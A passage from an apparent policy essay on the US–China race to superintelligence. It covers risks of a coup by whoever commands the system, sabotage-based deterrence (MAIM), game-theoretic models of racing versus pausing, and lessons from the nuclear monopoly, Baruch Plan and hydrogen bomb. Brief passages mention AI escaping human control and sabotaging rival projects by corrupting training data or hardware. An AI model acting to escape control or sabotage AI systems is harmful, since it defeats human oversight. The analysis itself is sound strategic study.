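Even if the United States won the race, avoided war and kept control of the system, someone would have to command it. Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage large enough to defeat foreign armies would also be enough to defeat everyone at home. Whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or a group within the security services, could carry out a coup far more easily than anyone can today, when a coup requires soldiers willing to obey illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as people may want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But choosing and enforcing those principles would require political and legal work as well as engineering.

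Even a single company that built superintelligence slowly could become dangerously powerful. A race makes this danger worse because a fast, secret project gives Congress, the courts and the public less chance to decide in advance who may use the system and for what. Since the danger would exist even without a race, it is a reason not to build superintelligence at all until such rules exist, not just to build it more slowly.

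It also weakens the argument that an American victory would protect democracy, because American democracy might not survive the victory intact. An American victory would probably still be better on this point than a Chinese one, since China is already a dictatorship, while the United States has elections, courts and a free press that might restrain whoever controlled the system.

### Where the argument could fail

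Katzke and Futerman's argument depends largely on the belief that superintelligence would be decisive. If nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, China would have much less reason to attack and the United States would have much less reason to race. Racing makes military sense only if superintelligence really would be decisive, but China might attack merely because its leaders believed it would be. Americans who promise to dominate the world with AI make China's leaders more likely to believe this.

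The argument is weaker if Chinese leaders do not yet understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman say the United States would then have no rival and so no reason to race, but it could still want to finish before a rival emerges. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to mobilise later, so the United States might hope to finish while China is still paying little attention. However, a crash programme would probably get China's attention.

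A government that puts survival first might attack to prevent a rival's dominance, or it might hold back because attacking a nuclear power is so dangerous. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires only a substantial risk of attack. But if leaders care more about supremacy than safety, showing them that a race is dangerous may not stop them from racing.

The case against haste depends only partly on these premises. If superintelligence turned out not to be decisive, the danger of preventive attack would shrink, but most of the safety argument would remain. AI that could not defeat a nuclear power might still help terrorists make biological weapons, or escape control and do great damage. People might also hand decisions to AI one at a time, because their competitors had done so, until they could no longer take those decisions back.

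### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share the fear of preventive attack but think governments could use that fear to prevent a race. They expect a great power to sabotage any project that might let a rival dominate it, or that might escape control and threaten everyone. If every government expected this, none would have much to gain from trying to build superintelligence first. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists in rough form and could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

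Governments would begin with mild sabotage. They would spy on a project through its workers' phones and messages, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developer might not know it had been attacked. If this failed, a government could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, but firing missiles would be close to a last resort.

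Developers would struggle to protect themselves against all of this. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in the American desert, because satellites would easily spot it and China could attack it.

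To reduce the risk of war, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments tell one another what would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. It also proposes building large data centres far from cities, and opening them to inspection so that nobody attacks one that runs only chatbots.

MAIM depends on governments knowing what their rivals are doing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with an earlier proposal to bomb any data centre that violated an international ban. That proposal works only if other countries can detect a dangerous level of progress, and if stopping progress at that level would prevent AI smarter than people. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Detection may also become harder over time.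 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and training methods to reduce the need for huge data centres, which would leave inspectors and spies with less to find.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor intelligence about rivals would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, and that inspections would help. They are right that MAIM did not create this problem, but it makes mistakes about a rival's progress more dangerous, because a threat of sabotage deters only if a government is prepared to carry it out. Inspections would also require some of the cooperation that MAIM was initially supposed to do without.

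Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it where AI starts doing AI research without people. Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary. They also think a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has shut down the American power grid.

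The comparison with the power grid is not very reassuring. Everyone would notice a grid failure, but a rival might not notice when a company's AI systems stopped needing human help to do research. The change could happen gradually inside an ordinary data centre, and the company itself might not be sure when it had happened.

Another objection is that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a government would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project, and that protecting it would take money and effort. They also doubt that any country would continue regardless of the consequences once it expected a strong response. If they are wrong about that, MAIM would slow a race rather than prevent it, and nuclear powers would repeatedly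 attack each other's projects.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the parallel with nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise their objections, a victim of AI sabotage could not reliably retaliate or tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliation, so developers would fear sabotage whoever carried it out. That answers the objection about deterrence but leaves the danger of escalation, because a government that did not know who had attacked its data centres might strike back at the wrong country.

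Escalation is the most serious problem with deterrence. If developers learned to protect themselves from hackers and saboteurs, missiles might be the only way left to stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing on a data centre that it wrongly believes holds a rival's most advanced project. They still think deterrence deserves study, because it might buy time for safety work. They do not know whether deterrence or an open race would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

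Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They admit that most governments do not yet see it that way. Until governments do, a threat to attack another country's data centres will not be very believable, and carrying it out would look like aggression. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about how rivals might react to an American crash programme than as a policy the United States could rely on.

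### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans and US-linked groups created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may profit from policies meant to beat China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, wrote in 2025 that governments were spending relatively little on frontier models, researchers were still moving between countries and many companies were publishing their models. They would expect none of this in a real race. Stokes's finding that AGI is not a formally defined national goal in China also suggests that China is not racing.

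Each of these signs has another possible explanation. Private companies pay for most frontier development in the United States, so low government spending does not show that nobody is racing. A company that is behind may publish its models to win customers. China's shortage of compute is also not evidence of how fast it would go if it had more chips.

There is also evidence that some people in China want superintelligence. Alibaba has announced a roadmap to build it, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report whose headline said China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan's mention of AGI and the army's search for Nvidia chips could be early signs of a race.

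A Chinese company may publish a roadmap to superintelligence to attract customers and investors, and it cannot commit the government to a national programme. China's army may want AI for targeting or logistics without expecting superintelligence. Neither would show that Beijing is directing its companies, chips and electricity towards reaching superintelligence first. The public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies aim for superintelligence, but that its government has not visibly committed to a race. That could change quickly, and outsiders might not notice at first.

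### Whether American restraint would help

People who favour racing have a strong reply, which is that American restraint does not bind China. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the world might face the same dangers a little later, with China in control of the technology. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example that supports this reply. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if they do not build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will and will then either lose control or dominate the United States. If they care only about national survival, they will build it.

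The example leaves out two effects that could change the answer. Building superintelligence might provoke an attack, and if that added more than 10 percentage points to the risk, restraint would be safer. American restraint might also make China less likely to build superintelligence. If it cut China's chance from 20 percent to 8 percent, restraint would be safer even without any risk of an attack.

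There are reasons to expect that a slower American programme would slow China's. Chinese leaders would have less to fear, and Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy. But nobody knows how large the effect would be, and China might use the time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether the United States should race if China were certain to race whatever the United States did. They argue that no country is certain to race, and that when one country races, others become more likely to.

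Hendrycks and his co-authors, who oppose a race, also doubt that a voluntary moratorium would last. Armed forces want some of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of continuing in secret. Those who favor a race therefore have a convincing reply to proposals for an unconditional halt that China could ignore without being caught.

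It is much less convincing as an argument for racing now. The United States could protect its models from theft, watch for a large Chinese programme and keep its advantage in compute without cutting back on safety. It could also offer to slow down if China did the same. Katzke and Futerman think both countries would accept this bargain if each trusted the other to keep it, because both would be safer without a race. How long the United States could wait for an answer would depend on the size of its lead and how soon it would notice that China had begun to race.

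## What game theory says about racing and pausing

Whether the two countries would accept Katzke and Futerman's bargain to slow down together depends on their incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to examine those incentives. A model of an AI race gives each country a few options and scores every outcome for both. Researchers then look for stable outcomes, in which neither country could do better by changing only its own choice.

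These models are useful for working out what a government would have to believe for racing to be its better choice. Their numbers are guesses, so they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each country does better by racing, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

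*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, presents a model that can become either game. Two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them will reach AGI first. The winner gets a payoff *A*, and the loser gets a smaller payoff *B*, since it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse or war.

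Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, a country that holds back alone has a 25 percent chance of winning, and danger lowers a payoff by 1. Each cell below gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Cost of danger = 1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 5 each, when they would get 6 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the next case, the penalty for danger rises to 3 and everything else stays the same.

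| Cost of danger = 3 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint is now stable, but a mutual race is too, because a country that held back alone would get 1 instead of 3. The change happens where *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example. This is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by racing alone, multiplied by how much better winning is than losing.

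Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore estimating that the danger is small compared with the prize. The rivalry between the two countries does not determine whether that is true. A trust dilemma does not guarantee peace either. With the payoffs in the second table, the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that China will do the same. This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

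Their model also favours racing by assuming that both countries bear the full cost as soon as one of them accelerates. A country that joins a race therefore adds no danger, so its best reply to a racing rival is always to race, however terrible the catastrophe. This would no longer follow if a second racer made things worse, or if a careful competitor might still win and build a safe system.

### How much safety a racer gives up

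Much of this work builds on an older model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

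When nobody knows how capable anyone is, the solution is short enough to follow. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes slightly more likely to win, and gains more from this the more it dislikes its rivals. But it also adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. For *n* teams, the two effects balance at

*s* = μ / (*en*),

where μ is the range of capability among the teams, measured against what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. (If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution.)

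If there are two teams, enmity is 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. If enmity and μ stay the same but there are five teams, *s* falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers the risk to 20 percent.

In this model, more information about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. The risk rises from zero to 33 percent if the two teams each learn their own capability, and to 42 percent if they also learn each other's. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team ahead by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. But the teams choose once and cannot respond to what they see, so they can use information only to calculate how much safety to sacrifice. The model therefore does not cover close monitoring of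 Chinese progress that would let the United States respond to cheating.

### Four thresholds for pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to governments. It replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, and allows a catastrophe to do much more harm than a victory does good. The paper is a preprint, and two of its contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. But readers can easily check the algebra and try different numbers.

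| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between leader and follower | 0.1 |
| *W* | Winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all) | 1 |
| *C* | Cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| σ | Uncertainty about who will win | 0.1 |
| *s* | Chance that the winner keeps control | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

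A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if it loses to a rival that keeps control of its AI, and −*C* if either side loses control. If *W* is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a *C* of 3 means that catastrophe is three times as far below a safe loss as victory is above it. An official who thought Chinese dominance was as bad as catastrophe would set *C* to 0.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

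*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. In the example *P* is 73 percent, which leaves the follower with 27 percent. Racing while the rival pauses is worth 0.15 of capability, more than the whole gap. The follower could raise its chance to 62 percent by racing alone, and the leader could raise its own to 92 percent.

To find when a country would pause, Roussel and colleagues set its expected payoff from pausing equal to its payoff from racing and solve for *C*. They define *B* as (1 − *s*)/σ, here 1.5, to represent the boost from racing. The leader pauses alongside a pausing rival if

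*C* > [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

With the example's values this is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.269 − 1, or about 0.39. The follower's threshold has *P* in place of 1 − *P*, because the follower has more ground to gain, and comes to about 2.8. Against a racing rival, the leader pauses only if

*C* > [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

which is about 4.3. The follower's version, again with *P*, is about 13.4.

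These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds", three of which appear as *C* rises.

| *C* | Leader | Follower | Stable outcome | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Does what the follower does | Races regardless | Both race | Preemption |
| 3 | Does what the follower does | Does what the leader does | Both pause, or both race | Trust |
| 5 | Pauses regardless | Does what the leader does | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

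At *C* = 2 the follower causes the race. The leader would rather pause if the follower did, but the follower prefers a 62 percent chance of a risky win to a 27 percent chance of a safe one. Both would be better off pausing together. If the United States is the leader, this supports the common American worry that China would exploit a pause, but not the idea that the United States should race even if China stopped.

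At *C* = 3 the difficulty is trust. The formulas imply that the leader should pause if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will, whereas the follower should pause only if it is about 86 percent sure that the leader will. Most American discussion of verification concerns how to check on China, but in this example China would need far more reassurance about the United States than the United States would need about China.

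The fourth world appears when the gap is wider. At a gap of 0.3, the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning an even contest, and still has an 82 percent chance if it pauses while the follower races. Both of the leader's thresholds fall below zero, so it pauses whatever the follower does. The follower's threshold for joining a pause rises to about 3.9, so at *C* = 2 it races while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this result Subversion. The leader's pause still reduces the chance of catastrophe, from 15 percent if both race to under 3 percent, because the follower seldom wins.

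That is the best formal support for building a lead and using it for safety. The leader can pause alone when its lead is comfortably larger than the ground it would lose by pausing. But the model does not translate a gap of 0.1 or 0.3 into months, and it leaves out the dangers of building the lead. If China had a 5 percent chance of winning, it might consider a preventive attack, which the model does not include as an option.

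### How far the result depends on the guesses

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. With the gap at 0.1 and *C* at 2, a race was certain when σ was 0.1. If σ doubles to 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, the follower pauses if the leader does, and the only stable outcome is a mutual pause. Nobody has measured σ, which reflects how often luck outweighs capability. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all, but in their formula somebody always wins.

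The 15 percent risk from racing is a judgement based on expert surveys. If the risk were 5 percent, racing would be more attractive, and the follower would need a *C* of about 4.8 before it joined a pause.

The winner's advantage, *W*, is the input governments could most easily change. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits and some of its security, the race at *C* = 2 becomes a trust dilemma. American promises of dominance raise *W*, but Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China of non-interference and shared benefits would lower it if China believed the offer. A general belief that nuclear deterrents will survive superintelligence would also lower *W*, and if Fearon's arguments are right, they probably will survive.

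Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would raise *C* and make a pause easier. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that November, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order and dismissed warnings about safety. The evidence is also mostly Western, but in their model the follower's view of the danger usually determines whether a mutual pause is stable.

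The model also omits a third choice, which is to keep developing while spending more on safety. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding it in later work and expect it would sometimes be the best option. Most proposals before the American government take this approach.

### A pause in which somebody still builds it

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the contest has a winner even when both countries choose the cautious option, which the paper calls a moratorium. The leader values a mutual pause at 0.73 because it has a 73 percent chance of building superintelligence safely before its rival does. RAND's model also assumes that one country is certain to reach AGI. Both models therefore compare reckless and careful development, and neither tests whether countries would agree not to build superintelligence.

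That question needs a different calculation. Suppose that if both countries stop, nobody builds superintelligence, and give that outcome a value of 0. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe −*C*. A country that broke the halt alone would have no competitor, so it would win, with some probability *p* of catastrophe. It gains by breaking the halt only if 1 − *p* is greater than *pC*, or in other words if

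*p* < 1 / (1 + *C*).

If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the halt is stable once the risk exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, a risk above 1 percent is enough. At the 15 percent risk in Roussel's model, catastrophe would have to be more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good for the halt to be stable.

This formula omits the harm of losing the race, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has really stopped. That harm matters a great deal when the country is unsure whether its rival has stopped. Fear of Chinese dominance is therefore a strong reason to demand inspections, but a weak reason to reject a halt that inspectors could verify.

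The calculation also depends on how much leaders value the status quo. The figure of 5.7 is based on the assumption that doing without superintelligence is no better than losing the race safely. If leaders put today's balance of power halfway between defeat and victory, a *C* of about 2.3 would be enough to keep them to the halt. An American president who thought the United States was already ahead might value the status quo even more. One who expected superintelligence to cure most diseases might value it much less, as might a Chinese leader who thought that time favoured the United States.

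### Whether greater danger deters a race

In all these calculations, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true once a race is under way. Suppose two countries have equally dangerous systems, each with a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each country expects the other to deploy at any moment. A country faces the same 15 percent risk whether it waits or deploys first, but if no catastrophe occurs, it wins only if it deployed first. The risk therefore doesn't affect its choice, however many people the catastrophe would kill.

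Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which both players deploy even though each expects a net loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected losses rise while the incentive to go first stays the same. Tan also expects smaller disasters to be poor deterrents, because they leave the prize for winning intact. To eliminate the region, players would have to share the prize or face liability large enough to cover the harm unsafe deployment does to both. Liability might restrain a company, but no court could impose it on the United States or China, so sharing the prize is the practical remedy between governments.

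This logic holds only if the rival is certain to deploy and its system is exactly as dangerous as one's own; otherwise the risks do not cancel. In Roussel's example at *C* = 5, the leader pauses even against a racing follower because pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 9 percent. Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to timing, because Abraham and colleagues study countries that have not yet committed themselves, whereas Tan's players assume that the rival is accelerating. Together, the two models suggest that an agreement is easier to reach before each side has concluded that the other will never stop.

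Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that danger can deter a race when developers can change speed at any time. They model two firms but think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed speed *g*. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

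The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Of the two patterns, only racing lasts if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and only pacing lasts if it is above (1 − *g*)α. In between, either can last. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at a hazard of 0.9 the firms might do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Danger deters racing here, unlike in Tan's model, because a firm that slows down makes the world safer. Faster safety research also favours pacing, since a racer then gets ahead of a careful rival more slowly.

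Under this kind of pacing, the leader eventually stops or slows while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up, after which they move forward together. The leader accepts this because it would rather share a safe market than dominate a dangerous one. An American government might not view losing its lead over China that way.

### Agreements that last more than one round

In Roussel's model, countries choose once, simultaneously, whether to race or hold back, and never find out whether the other side cheated. Real governments can watch, wait and retaliate. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In this version, both hold back, but if either is caught racing, both race from then on.

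The threat can keep both countries from racing even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the first table, and if the countries earn the same from ordinary AI whether they race or not, a country gains by cheating only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive in the round before the other side reacts. If the chance is 10 percent, the cheater would probably gain nothing from its head start and would lose an agreement worth keeping. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, or if racing earns more money in the meantime.

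Secrecy has the same effect as a slow reaction. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing breaks down if the delay exceeds a certain length. This is a reason to inspect the models laboratories are running internally as well as those they have released.

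Repeated play does not help in every model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the highest economic growth, but each does best to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation on non-proliferation becomes possible only after Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of the technology. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will prevent a race, but in Root's starting model sabotage is part of the rivalry, and both economies grow more slowly than they would with cooperation.

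### Races between American companies

Most of these models treat the United States as a single player. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) instead models three competing companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule limits how much compute each may use to make models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. That rule is chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff and ignores the harm to everyone else.

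The companies race because each bears only part of the danger it creates and each hopes to beat the others to a commercial prize. In Gan's main case, competition for the prize matters more. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Safety spending is no substitute for a limit on speed. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race because it does not change the reward for speed.

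The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the speed in that scenario, so the model is not evidence that they will go that fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, no setting would reproduce that speed. The finding that a common rule works better than one company's restraint is easier to believe than the figure of 69 months, because it follows from the companies' incentives and does not require the risk to be 75 percent.

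An American rule would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not their Chinese competitors, so to Beijing it would look much like one company's restraint on a larger scale. It could still end the race among the American companies, but how much that helped would depend on how close the Chinese companies were and whether they slowed down too.

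## What past weapons and technology races show

The outcome in most of those models depends on how strong each government thinks its rival is and whether it expects the rival to match its restraint. American leaders had to make both judgements in each of the cases below, when they decided whether to build or keep a technology that a rival also wanted. Archives and later events have shown how accurate those judgements were.

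### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German atomic bomb. Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one by 1942, but American intelligence officers didn't discover this until late in 1944. The project continued anyway, and by August 1945 the United States was the only country with the bomb. It kept that monopoly until 29 August 1949. A talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010) describes those four years as the only time when a single country could explode nuclear weapons.

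The American nuclear monopoly brought great influence but little control over the Soviet Union. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. People who favour racing can fairly argue that this was a weak test of the value of being first. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to deliver them. Each new bomb needed uranium or plutonium that took months to produce, whereas a company can copy a working AI as soon as it has computers to run it on. American leaders also never seriously tried to use the monopoly to stop the Soviet programme.

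The U.S. government also did not know how long its nuclear monopoly would last. It put great effort into predicting the end, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, but the first Soviet test surprised even those whose forecasts were roughly right. The historian David Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, explains that the United States noticed the test only because it had just finished a system for detecting distant explosions. Moscow said nothing until President Harry Truman announced the test three weeks later. A government that plans to use the time its lead provides to work on safety would need to measure that lead more accurately.

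Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb sooner. *The Secret of the Soviet Hydrogen Bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that this bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, would let key AI ideas leak, so rivals would be close behind and little time would remain for safety work. Ord concludes that AI companies should not put off this work until just before they build a very powerful system.

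### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to trade its nuclear monopoly for an international agreement, much as Aschenbrenner would trade a lead in AI. A report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the authority's staff would need to be among the world's best nuclear scientists, because inspectors who did no research might not recognise a new threat.

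Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added a provision that no country could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as international controls took effect. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up an international authority. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, reports the Soviet argument that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others.

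The UN commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss's (1946) report from the meeting, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

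Historians and policy researchers disagree about why the plan failed. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to reject AI agreements for the same reason if the terms lock in one country's lead. They also point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. But they also find the episode somewhat encouraging, because powerful people seriously considered plans that would normally have looked naive.

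Soviet documents suggest that better terms might not have helped. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international inspectors under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that he may have wanted only to deny the United States a political advantage. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin had understood Truman would not give up his.

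This is the closest precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan, and it counts against the plan. The United States turned out to have a four-year lead, twice what he wants in AI, and could not use it to get an agreement. Stalin expected to catch up, so he had little reason to accept terms that would have stopped him. China might be more willing to accept such terms if it believed it could never catch up.

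Opponents of racing put more weight on what came afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues that the nuclear arms race brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. It cites President John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and even. Kennedy's estimate is good evidence that getting the bomb first did not make the country safe, but it does not show that the country would have been safer with a Soviet monopoly, which few Americans would have preferred.

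### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", in which an atomic bomb would set off nuclear fusion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. The committee thought the bomb would be hundreds of times more powerful than existing ones, with its power limited only by what a carrier could deliver. No member supported making the work a high priority.

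Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the Super, which they feared could become "a weapon of genocide". Some people worried that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. The six replied that an American programme would not deter the Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs.

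Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to make the promise depend on the Soviet response. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought American instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

The committee wanted to give up one especially dangerous weapon while strengthening the rest of the arsenal. It recommended a greater effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield and studies of how to produce more nuclear material. This position resembles the option of forgoing superintelligence and developing narrower AI.

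The Commission decided it could not settle the question by itself and put the choice to Truman in a report printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb prevailed by arguing that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb sooner than expected and might already be ahead on the next one. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

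| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
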